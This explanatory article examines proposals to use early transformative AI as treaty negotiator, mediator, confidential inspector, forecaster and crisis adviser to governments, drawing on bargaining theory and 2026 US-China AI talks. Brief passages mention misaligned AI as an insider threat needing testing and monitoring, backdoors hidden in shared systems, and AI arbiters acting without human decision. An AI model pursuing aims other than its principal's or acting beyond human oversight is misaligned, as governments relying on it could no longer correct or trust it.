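# Early AI as Negotiator, Treaty Inspector and Strategic Adviser to Governments

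## What governments might ask early AI to do

Some researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence propose that governments use it to help negotiate agreements with other states, check that those states keep them, forecast events, and advise leaders in a crisis. They mostly mean *early transformative AI*, the first AI systems able to change the course of economies, research or international affairs, before far stronger ones exist. They hope these systems could help states deal with dangers, including those from AI itself, that develop too fast for ministries to handle. The main worry is that a government may be unable to tell good strategic advice from bad before acting on it, and sometimes not even afterward.

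### Two states and six weeks

In a hypothetical case, two rival states learn that a new kind of laboratory machine lets a small team build a virus capable of starting a pandemic. Each state owns a few dozen of the machines, some of them in military laboratories. Neither government wants a race, and both would accept a limit if the other kept to it. But one of them will open a factory for the machines in six weeks, and officials on both sides expect a deal to be impossible after that.

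The two foreign ministries start by bargaining over how many machines each side may keep, whether vaccine research counts, and who pays for the factory that never opens. Human teams can work through a handful of packages of terms in six weeks. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle the arrival of advanced AI, outlines another approach. Each government gives its aims and limits to a *delegate*, an AI system that negotiates for one party. The delegates talk through a *mediator*, a person or system that serves all parties and proposes terms to them. The mediator knows each side's private limits and keeps them secret, so it can search for packages that both would accept but neither would risk suggesting. Each delegate then returns to its government with a proposal and an explanation of what the government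 would have to concede to get a better one.

Suppose two states agree on a cap. *Verification*, the process of establishing whether each side complies, is difficult because the laboratory logs that would reveal a breach also contain military and commercial secrets. In *confidential monitoring*, an AI reads the secret data and reports only the agreed findings. In Forethought's version, both states hire one AI auditor and agree on the questions it must answer. The auditor reads the logs, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and writes a report for both sides. The report answers the questions and describes how good the auditor's access was and whether anyone tried to distort its conclusions. The operator then deletes the logs from the auditor's servers.

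Both governments also want forecasts, such as whether the other side's parliament will ratify by spring or how likely a third state is to build the machines within two years. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a forecasting system that takes such a question in ordinary language and restates it with a date and an observable event that will settle it. The system then gathers comparable past cases and current information, and gives a probability with an explanation.

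In the fourth week, an unexplained illness spreads through a town near one of the rival's military laboratories. The head of government in the other capital has perhaps a day to judge whether this is an accident, a weapons test or an ordinary outbreak, and whether to accuse the rival, wait or close the border. An *adviser* is an AI system that supplies assessments, forecasts or recommendations while a human formally decides. In the February sketches, the closest thing to a crisis adviser is automated scenario planning. An official describes the situation and a possible response, and the software simulates what happens next hundreds of times. Language models play the main actors, and another acts as referee. The software then reports which outcomes were common and which turning points led to them.

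| Job | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it | When an error comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating terms | One government's aims, limits and private facts | A draft deal and an account of the trade-offs | Negotiators, then the ministers who sign | Sometimes at ratification, often years into the agreement; a better deal that nobody proposed may never surface |
| Checking compliance | The inspected state's secret records, and questions that both sides agreed | Answers to those questions, with a note on the quality of access | Both governments | Within days or weeks for a false accusation; after years or never for a missed breach |
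| Forecasting | A question with a date, plus public and secret information | A probability | Ministries and planners | On the date, though a single result barely tests a probability |
| Advising in a crisis | Intelligence reports, diplomatic and military options | An assessment, a set of options, perhaps a recommendation | The head of government | After the decision, if at all |

The jobs differ most in how easily their results can be checked. Forecasts are easy to check because, as Forethought points out, anyone can score them once the questions resolve. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. In a crisis, a leader sees only what followed from the choice they made. If a head of government waits and the outbreak fades, the advice to wait may have been wise or merely lucky. This is a large part of why strategic advice may need more trust than most work people give to AI.

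### Principals, aims and decisions

The *principal* of an adviser or negotiator is the person, office or state it acts for. An AI is *aligned* when it pursues what its principal intends, and *misaligned* when it pursues something else. Alignment concerns an AI's aims rather than its competence. An aligned forecaster can be badly wrong about a ratification vote, while a misaligned one can steer its user badly even if all its forecasts are right.

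It can be unclear who an AI model's principal is. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memorandum from a group that tests AI models for deception, defines a model as misaligned when its goals, and therefore its behaviour, depart from what its developers or deployers intended. For a model inside a ministry, the developer is a company and the deployer is the state, and they can want different things. Early in 2026, the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic had a major contract dispute over ethical constraints on AI in warfare and national surveillance, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). If a model kept to a company's limits against a ministry's wishes, the ministry could consider it misaligned while the company considered it aligned.

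A mediator raises a different difficulty because it serves all the parties at once. A delegate can rightly win every contested point for its own state, but a mediator that did this for one party would be unfair to the others.

In every row of the table, a human acts on the output, but Forethought has also described systems that would act without waiting for one. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) raises the possibility that states could empower sufficiently robust systems to enforce certain treaty provisions. Forethought's later coordination sketches include AI adjudicators whose rulings would release money from escrow automatically, with a human appeal that the parties would seldom need. Such systems would make decisions rather than recommendations, although the difference shrinks if a leader accepts every recommendation from an AI adviser for lack of time to do anything else.

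### Treaties about AI

The invented treaty on laboratory machines would use an AI inspector, but its subject is biology. The same inspector could in principle read the records of a nuclear plant or a fishing fleet. Treaties about AI are a separate matter, and states could police one without AI, using human inspectors and satellites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building AI far beyond human ability under present conditions, has drafted such a treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, Article I would bar signatories from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence and from letting others in their jurisdiction work towards it. Article XII acknowledges a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities that are developing it, if other methods fail.

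States might also want AI to help check agreements about AI itself. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for the risks of rapid gains in AI capability, and to prepare ways to verify compliance. It cited a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Data-centre logs are at least as secret as laboratory logs, so an AI inspector that could read them without disclosing their contents would be useful here too.

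### Where the proposal came from

Forethought brought the four jobs together in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, published on 14 March 2025. It expects the market to produce most valuable AI applications soon after they become possible, and doubts that anyone could bring one forward by decades. But it thinks a deliberate push could gain weeks or months for commercially attractive tools, and many months or even years for tools that few companies have a reason to build. Treaty inspection looks like one of the latter. During fast progress, a few months could determine whether a protective tool arrives before or after the danger it addresses.

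One group can speed up a helpful tool by itself, for instance by collecting training data or writing a benchmark, but delaying a harmful tool more often takes wide agreement. On this basis, Forethought suggested that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) should focus on helpful tools immediately.

Some of these ideas draw on earlier work. Forethought relates its proposal to differential technological development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and to def/acc, a more recent slogan for a similar preference. The other source is writing on AI for collective decision-making. The coordination sketches cite the Habermas Machine, a 2024 system that drafts statements that people who disagree can jointly endorse. They also use "structured transparency" in the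 engineer Eric Drexler's sense, to mean arrangements that let an outsider learn particular facts from a body of data without seeing the rest.

The proposal can work only if there is time to carry it out, which is disputed. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (18 December 2025) describes one possible future, a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough rapidly produces superintelligence. Ministries would then face the hardest problems with much the same institutions they have today and almost no AI negotiators or inspectors. In another future, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, and the tools are in place before the most dangerous systems arrive. Forethought takes the sudden version seriously but finds the case for planning around it weak. It argues that existing AI already looks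 close to what some large changes would need, that technology rarely advances in big jumps, and that people can adopt a tool quickly once it is good enough.

Forethought's series *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, published on 5 February 2026, includes tools for forecasting and negotiation, a briefing system that prepares the relevant facts before a decision, and a "guardian angel" that warns users when they are about to do something they might regret. The last two are not designed specifically for heads of government, but it is easy to imagine a president using either.

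The same writings acknowledge that better coordination also helps companies collude and small groups plot coups, and that tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort rivals with credible threats. Forethought's judgement that some versions of these tools are worth speeding up depends on who gets them and how builders design them. Forethought also expected diplomacy to adopt coordination tools more slowly than business. It ranked the tools roughly by how achievable they are with present technology, with negotiation near the easy end and confidential monitoring last.

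### What governments already use

Officials have adopted general-purpose AI much faster than Forethought expected diplomats to adopt specialised AI tools. The US Office of Management and Budget's inventory for 2025, published on 14 April 2026, listed 3,611 AI uses across 56 federal agencies, up from 1,757 the year before (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026). About half, 1,818, had reached a pilot or full deployment. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in July 2025 that 11 agencies had reported 282 uses of generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, in 2024, up from 32 in 2023.

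Few of these uses of AI resemble statecraft. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that 54% of the Justice Department's entries support law enforcement and 45% of the Department of Veterans Affairs' entries support health and medical services.

The defence department has gone furthest in giving all its staff one tool. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gave them a version of Google's Gemini model for unclassified work. The department's release of 9 February 2026, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* (War Department, 2026), reported a million users. On 26 June its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2026), reported over 1.6 million. Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million on 1 September, in a workforce of 3 million. On 24 September *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*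 (Graham, 2026) attributed that number to a senior official. These figures don't show how often anyone acted on an answer.

Most of the work is paperwork, some of it on policy. In September 2026, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez), from the department's own news service, reported that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined the site, giving staff "a first, second and third opinion". The department wants its version of ChatGPT to support planning, policy, logistics and administration. In June, the CDAO had begun moving GAMECHANGER, its tool for searching defence policy, into the same site, starting with Gemini. An officer who wants to know what the rules require may therefore be asking a language model. Officials have also used AI to write reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, June 2026), so members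 of Congress now oversee the department partly by reading text that its AI drafted.

AI is coming closer to the role of strategic adviser on classified networks. On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft, to deploy their most advanced AI there. One purpose, according to the release as quoted by DefenseScoop, is to streamline "data synthesis", which in intelligence work means deciding what a busy reader sees. A memorandum from Apollo Research cites a Congressional Research Service finding that the department and the national security agencies use AI for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, in addition to its reported use in choosing targets. Apollo wants the government to treat such models like employees with security clearances, testing them before deployment and monitoring them afterwards.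 Most existing insider-threat rules refer to "a person", so they may not cover models.

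## Why rival states fail to agree, and how AI might help

Using AI as a negotiator or treaty inspector makes sense only if states often miss deals that would suit both sides. Political scientists have studied these failures mainly in the case of war, but their explanations are also relevant to a race to build advanced AI.

### The bargaining range

War costs lives and money, so two states that could foresee its result would do better to agree on that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) concluded that a government's hope of winning is not enough to explain a war. An explanation also has to show why the two sides could not find, or could not keep, a settlement that both preferred to war.

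In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs them cA and cB, measured on the same scale. On average, war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A therefore prefers a settlement to war if A gets more than p − cA, and B prefers one if A gets less than p + cB. Fearon calls the interval between those two numbers the *bargaining range*. Its width is cA + cB, so the costs of fighting make room for a deal.

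Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6 and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both would prefer any deal that gives A a share between 0.5 and 0.7. If A privately believes its chance of winning is 0.9 while B still believes it is 0.6, A wants at least 0.8 and B will concede at most 0.7, so no deal is possible. In general, a deal remains possible as long as A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of it by less than the combined cost of fighting. Here the gap is 0.3, which is more than the combined cost of 0.2.

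In an AI race, p is A's chance of getting there first, and the costs include any accidents caused by haste. The fit is imperfect because a race can harm countries that are not in it, and the winner may end up with nothing if it loses control of what it builds. But that loss of control would be a cost to both racers, so taking the danger seriously widens the bargaining range.

### Why states miss the deals that exist

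When two rational states disagree about their relative strength, each should suspect that the other knows something it doesn't, and they could share what they know. According to Fearon, they don't because both have reasons to lie. A state that exaggerates its strength may win concessions, and a state that hides a weapon may get to use it.

He shows how badly this damages communication by letting B announce, before A grabs any territory, which interests it would fight for. If B can announce anything without penalty, its best choice is whichever announcement leads A to grab the least, however willing B really is to fight, so A learns nothing. Costly signals, such as mobilising troops, carry information but can raise the risk of war.

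In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had far better intelligence about the forces in the region. But telling the Russians this would have achieved little, because a weak Japan would have had the same reason to boast.

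The other main obstacle Fearon identifies is that states cannot always commit themselves to a bargain. Suppose states A and B dispute territory that yields 1 unit a year for ten years, and each would lose a tenth of what is at stake by fighting. A's chance of winning is 0.6 now but will rise to 0.95 next year, when it finishes a new weapon. For B, war now is worth 4 units minus 1 for the fighting, or 3. Dividing the yield according to current strength would give B 4 units and A 6, which is better for both than war. But after the first year A has no reason to honour the split, because B would then do better to accept nothing than to fight. The most A can hand over before then is the first year's whole yield, 1 unit. This is less than the 3 units B expects from war, so B attacks now.

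The same logic makes a race for advanced AI dangerous. If one state expects a rival to become unstoppable within two years, it may prefer to confront that rival now rather than trust its promises of good behaviour. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that secrecy, and especially states' inability to commit, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

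Fearon finds it less convincing that some goods are impossible to divide. A dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War, and apparently no one proposed that the candidates take turns. Taking turns would have been politically unworkable, but nothing about a throne makes it impossible. States can also pay each other or trade concessions on other matters. With AI, they can share income, access to models and votes over their use, even though a decisive lead may look as indivisible as a throne.

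His article sets aside wars that begin because leaders miscalculate out of pride, or because they enjoy the gains while others suffer the harm. These wars matter here too, since an AI that helps two states bargain does not help when a president does not want to bargain.

### Which obstacles AI could ease

| What blocks a deal | Proposed AI help | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Secret facts, and reasons to bluff about them | A mediator; confidential monitoring | Reasons to mislead the mediator; findings that are sensitive in themselves |
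| Honest misjudgement of strength or danger | Forecasting systems whose records both sides accept | Events unlike anything in the record |
| Promises that will not bind later | Constant inspection; AI arbiters that can impose penalties | No one can penalise a state that has become far stronger |
| Goods that are hard to divide | A search through many side payments and linked concessions | Domestic refusal to divide the good at all |
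| Leaders who gain from conflict | Tools that let legislatures and citizens check official claims | Leaders can refuse to allow them |
| National pride | Little, and AI-written propaganda could make it worse | Nearly all of it |

AI looks most useful for overcoming secrecy, but even there it only partly helps. Forethought notes that, because of impossibility theorems about bargaining, a party will sometimes gain by misrepresenting its position to a mediator, unless the parties give up many good deals. It hopes for designs in which lying rarely helps or parties cannot easily tell when it would.

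An AI inspector could weaken the state it inspects even without leaking any documents. If a neutral machine had read Japan's war plans in 1904 and told the Tsar only that Japan's chances were about even, he might have believed it, even if he would have dismissed the same claim from Japan as boasting. But he might also have sent more troops east, which would have lowered Japan's chances. Japan would therefore have had good reason to refuse the inspection.

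How much an inspector can help rival states rely on each other's promises depends largely on how fast power shifts. Finding a breach within a week helps if the other side still has time to respond, but not if the breach is a breakthrough that settles the contest overnight. Inspection would therefore have to cover the build-up, such as the construction of data centres or the start of large training runs, while both states could still act.

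### The case for using early AI to govern advanced AI

The argument for giving early AI these jobs, applied to AI itself, has four premises:

1. A race to build advanced AI is worse for the racing states than a deal to limit it.
2. Secrecy and mistrust are what prevent the deal.
3. AI can reduce both.
4. It can do so before the race is over.

Forethought has written in support of all four. It thinks better coordination may be close to necessary for a safe transition to more powerful AI, because competition otherwise pushes developers to move as fast as they can. It also describes automated negotiation as a way for laboratories and nations to find alternatives to racing.

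Some states will doubt that racing is so bad. A government that expects to win easily and safely expects only small losses from racing, which leaves little to bargain over. If each side puts its losses at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the bargaining range is only 0.02 wide, and overoptimism of three percentage points about winning closes it. A deal would still exist for well-informed states, but it would be hard to find and barely worth the trouble. The claim that racing is so bad therefore depends on how likely haste is to cause disaster, which the racers dispute. Forecasts that both sides trusted could help by changing how much each expects to lose by racing.

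Others accept the danger but would rely on threats rather than treaties. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*), argues that a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and everyone's if it loses control. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, for instance with cyberattacks, and the threat alone might deter it. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

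This kind of deterrence requires cooperation, though not a signed limit on AI. The strategy calls for clear escalation protocols, transparency about AI infrastructure, and data centres far from cities, so that an attack does not grow into a wider war. Rivals would have to explain themselves to each other and believe the explanations. A state that misjudges how close its rival is could also sabotage the wrong project or wait too long. An AI inspector might be as useful to governments that rely on threats as to those that rely on treaties.

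### Political will and the talks of 2026

A simpler objection to the second premise is that governments may not want a deal. The record of the United States and China in 2026 gives this some support.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Semafor reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the goal as best practices to keep the models away from non-state actors. The two governments can easily share that goal, since neither gives anything up to the other. Even so, Semafor found sceptics who thought talking to China could backfire.

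In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) proposed modest talks in which the two countries would exchange technical practices on matters such as cybersecurity and AI failures. The talks would not include negotiating an agreement or discussing export controls.

Just before Xi visited Washington in September, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China felt the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi nevertheless urged safeguards at the summit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a standing dialogue due to meet again by November.

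The United States and China did not even use the same name for their dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". But in the announcements quoted by ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue".

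The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the US had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the meeting, and on the day of the meeting Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. On 20 November Bessent said the two men had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. In 2024 the two countries' leaders had agreed more narrowly to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control.

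Neither government appears to have proposed AI assistance for these talks. The September wording covers risks, benefits and incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent's aims for Shenzhen add methods of testing models before release and ways to keep humans in command. Officials could be preparing AI tools for the talks without announcing them, but the agenda is still too thin to give a delegate or a mediator much to work on.

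Given this record, an inspector alone probably wouldn't bring the two governments to a treaty, because one of them opposes strong limits in principle. Still, political will partly depends on what a government thinks is possible. The Straits Times reported that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Fearon's terms, that looks like a belief that the US has a high chance of winning and that racing has low costs, perhaps together with a fear that China would cheat. Better evidence about the costs, or a reliable way to detect cheating, could change that position, but not the position of a leader who opposes limits for their own sake.

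Rivals have also worked together on verification and safety technology when they had little trust in each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US and the Soviet Union cooperated on methods of nuclear verification during the Cold War. In the early 1960s the US shared basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the designs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

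Cooperation on AI safety is riskier, because safety research can also make models more capable. Cooperating could help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to hide a backdoor in a shared system. Bucknall and colleagues weighed these risks and judged that research on verification and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for rivals to pursue together. This suggests that the two governments could start developing these tools while they still disagree about the treaty.

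### Whether the help would come in time

The premise that AI can ease secrecy and mistrust is partly a prediction. Forethought wrote that the security needed for high-stakes automated negotiation was not yet possible, and that no one knew how to make an AI delegate serve its principal's deeper interests rather than just please its principal. It recommends starting with small bargains, such as setting an office thermostat, and moving on to larger ones. This is sensible, but success with thermostats is weak evidence of how a system would behave when a foreign intelligence service is trying to corrupt it.

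AI may also make the obstacles worse before it helps with them. Faster research gives each state more secrets and makes larger shifts in power possible, and those shifts make promises hard to believe. AI-assisted spying could reduce secrecy, though it would hardly build trust.

The objection about timing is stronger. Two rivals would trust only a very capable AI to judge a treaty, and by the time one exists, the leading state may be close to winning the race. Better technology also can't remove all of the delay, because a forecaster needs months or years of resolved questions before anyone can rely on its record, and parliaments ratify treaties at their own pace.

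The usual reply is that AI tools can still help if they arrive after the danger begins. If a tool comes a year after the risk of conflict starts to rise, bringing it forward by six months halves the unprotected period. Many useful tools also don't have to act as a judge that both sides trust. One foreign ministry could use a system to compare hundreds of draft packages without the other side trusting it. These are good reasons to start early with modest tools, but they offer little reassurance about inspection, which is the hardest to build of the coordination tools Forethought discusses.

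### Threats, cartels and early deals

The features that would make AI useful to rival states are secrecy and binding force. They are also useful for extortion and conspiracy.

In the example with costs of 0.1, suppose that A can bind itself, through an AI that no one can overrule, to fight unless it gets 0.69. B gives in, because the remaining 0.31 is slightly better than the 0.3 it expects from war, and A takes almost the whole gain from peace. B can likewise bind itself to fight unless it gets 0.49. If both do so at once, their demands add up to 1.18 for something worth 1, and they are certain to fight. Each state therefore has a reason to bind itself first, which creates a race between them, even though the tool was meant to make promises credible. AI arbiters could refuse to enforce threats, but a state that wants to make threats would build an arbiter that does not refuse.

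Similar tools would help conspirators inside a country. Price-fixers and coup plotters have to find each other and worry that one of them will talk, and a confidential AI intermediary could ease both problems. Forethought observes that small groups with clear interests already act together more easily than large ones. It also worries that people may behave more selfishly when automated enforcement replaces the social ties that now reward decency.

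Forethought replies that better coordination would also help the rest of society organise against cartels and plots. It adds that people will build these tools anyway, so careful builders who start early can influence which versions spread and who gets them. It also argues that some versions are hard to abuse, such as software that openly helps a group reach agreement, or widely available tools that predict how an institution's rules could be exploited.

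The claim that people will build these tools anyway is a better argument for shaping them than for building them faster. The versions that are hard to abuse are mostly open, but rival states need confidentiality. One safeguard would be to run confidential systems only for parties that publicly declare that they have a deal, while letting them keep its terms and the evidence secret. That would exclude most cartels and coups, but also the secret understandings that states sometimes use to end a crisis.

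A treaty can also do harm by lasting too long. Its terms reflect the power and knowledge of the day, so a deal on advanced AI might fix one country's lead, or one generation's ideas about safe systems, for decades. Forethought worries that humanity could lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them well. Early agreements could be kept narrow and given expiry dates and regular reviews, but terms that can be reopened give each side less assurance. In the ten-year example, B needs to know that A will still honour the split in the second year, so B would fear a clause that let A reopen the terms then. Narrow deals avoid some of this problem. A channel for reporting AI incidents would be nearly as useful if it were temporary, because neither side has to give up its position in the race to use it.

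## AI as negotiator and mediator

Because an AI delegate serves one government and an AI mediator serves all the parties, developers would have to train them differently, and governments have different reasons to distrust each.

### From private aims to a draft deal

In the invented treaty on laboratory machines, a foreign ministry would first give its delegate the files on the dispute. The delegate would then ask about anything the files don't settle, such as whether the ministry would give up three machines to keep vaccine research out of the count. In Forethought's design, the delegate uses the answers to model the ministry's preferences, estimates how the talks are likely to go, and chooses a strategy.

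A trusted third party could run the mediator that the delegates talk through. When the stakes are high, the mediator could instead rely on cryptographic security and code that everyone can read. The mediator may also question the ministries directly before it searches for terms.

If the delegate is unsure what its ministry would want on an important issue, it refers the question to the ministry. Someone has to set the threshold for these referrals. If it is too low, officials end up doing the negotiating themselves through slow software, and if it is too high, the delegate may concede something nobody authorised. At the end, the ministry gets a proposal, which it can accept, reject or send back.

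Forethought would train the delegate to get results that the party it represents considers good. It would train the mediator to reach fair terms while giving the parties as little reason as possible to mislead it, though a theorem from 1983 limits how far this can succeed.

### What honesty costs

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller with one object and a potential buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them and can only guess what it is worth to the other. They proved that no procedure can produce a sale whenever the buyer values the object more, give neither side a reason to lie, leave neither expecting a loss from taking part, and need no outside money. The result holds if the two ranges of possible values overlap and every value within them is possible. It also applies to mediators, because a mediator who privately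 asked both sides for their values could reproduce the outcome of any bargaining game.

A buyer or seller can usually gain from a small lie. A buyer who understates the object's worth risks losing the sale but pays less if it goes through. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* shows that a buyer will be honest in every case only if the buyer receives, on average, the whole gain from the trade. The same is true of the seller, so keeping both honest would require giving them twice the gain that the trade creates.

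Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If both sides knew both values, they would trade whenever the buyer's was higher, and the average gain would be 1/6, counting cases without a sale as zero. Getting both sides to report their values honestly would require giving them 2/6 on average, so an outsider would have to add 1/6. Without that subsidy, the best procedure allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) gives the resulting average gain as 9/64, about 84% of the gain with full information.

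| Procedure | When a sale happens | Worthwhile sales completed | Average gain | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both values known | Buyer's value is higher | 100% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best procedure without a subsidy | Buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4 | 56% | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Seller's value is below 1/2 and buyer's is above it | 50% | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises profit | Buyer's value is higher by at least 1/2 | 25% | 1/12, half of it for the broker | 50% |

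A simple game reaches the 84%. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a seller who would accept as little as 0.3 asks for 0.45, and a buyer who would pay up to 0.5 offers about 0.42. They don't trade, although any price between 0.3 and 0.5 would have suited both.

A fixed price is a useful baseline for judging more complex mediators. A mediator that ignores what both parties say and sets a price of 1/2 achieves 75% of the possible gain, and nobody can profit by lying to it. In this example, the best possible design adds only about nine percentage points.

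Treaties differ from this sale in ways that could help. A third state can pay for part of a settlement. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk, and a government that fears failed talks may be that risk-averse. Treaties also cover several issues at once. Figueroa's *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) includes international agreements among such bargains, but still treats private information as a serious obstacle to good deals. The treaty equivalent of the 84% figure is unknown.

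### A mediator that reads the files

The theorem assumes that a mediator must rely on each party to report its own limits. An AI that could read cabinet papers might not have to. If an authentic memo records the lowest share a government would accept, the mediator doesn't need to offer that government better terms in exchange for honesty, and every worthwhile deal could go through.

An inventor can't show a buyer an idea without the risk that the buyer will take it. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) describes an arrangement in which each side sends an AI agent into secure hardware, where the agents can inspect the invention and bargain. According to *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the hardware releases the invention and the payment together if the agents agree. If the hardware's security holds, neither party learns more about the other's secrets than the outcome reveals.

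The outcome can still reveal a lot, though. Suppose a mediator reads that the seller would accept 0.3 and the buyer would pay 0.7, and proposes 0.5 because it always splits the difference. The buyer can then calculate the seller's limit from its own. In later talks between the same states, knowing that limit could be worth more than the deal. The mediator could instead pick a random price between the limits, and the buyer would learn only that the seller's limit was no higher than that price. But one side may then have to accept an unfavorable price and believe that it was picked at random.

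Governments would also start writing their files with the AI mediator in mind. A ministry could overstate its minimum terms in a memo and keep the real minimum in the minister's head. This is harder than lying to a foreign envoy because the ministry must also mislead its own staff, but ministries already keep secrets from their staff. Giving the mediator access to the files would therefore probably reduce the problem the theorem describes without eliminating it, and the states that gain most from bluffing would be the least willing to open their files.

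### Why a mediator must be able to walk out

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) examines what a mediator can do between states when nobody can enforce the mediator's proposals. In its model, two states dispute something worth 1, and each knows whether it is weak or strong but not whether the other is.

Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a strong state would win 80% of the rest against a weak one, and each state is equally likely to be weak or strong. A strong state expects 0.64 of the prize from fighting a weak rival and 0.4 from fighting a strong one. If it doesn't know which it faces, it expects 0.52 from war, so it rejects an equal split.

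The best mediator meets each state alone and asks how strong it is. When both are weak, the mediator proposes equal shares. When only one is strong, the mediator offers that state a 0.64 share about 70% of the time and equal shares otherwise. When both are strong, it proposes equal shares three times in seven and otherwise quits, which in the model means war. A strong state offered half therefore can't tell whether its rival is weak. Given the odds, it values fighting at exactly half, and it accepts. A weak state doesn't gain by bluffing, because two claims of strength often end in war. With these numbers, war breaks out one time in seven. Hörner and colleagues show that an arbitrator with the power to impose terms could not do better.

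Developers would naturally train AI mediators to reach agreements that users like, but a mediator that kept looking for a deal after both sides had claimed to be strong would encourage weak states to bluff. Hörner and colleagues argue that mediation may work no better than direct talks if mediators cannot commit to quitting. Software could have an advantage here, since a published rule for quitting may be more believable than a human envoy's threat to leave. But few governments would want to use a program designed to let some wars happen.

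### Experiments with AI mediators

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in Britain. In small groups, participants privately wrote opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used those rankings to run a simulated election and showed the group the winners. Participants ranked these statements, criticised the favourite in private, and received revised versions.

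To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator, with a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The machine wrote longer statements, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result is only weak evidence of how the machine would compare with a professional diplomat.

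Deliberation with the machine also changed opinions, moving groups towards agreement. The gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question widened by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. Groups also converged in the rounds where a human mediator's statement won, so the private consultation may matter more than the machine.

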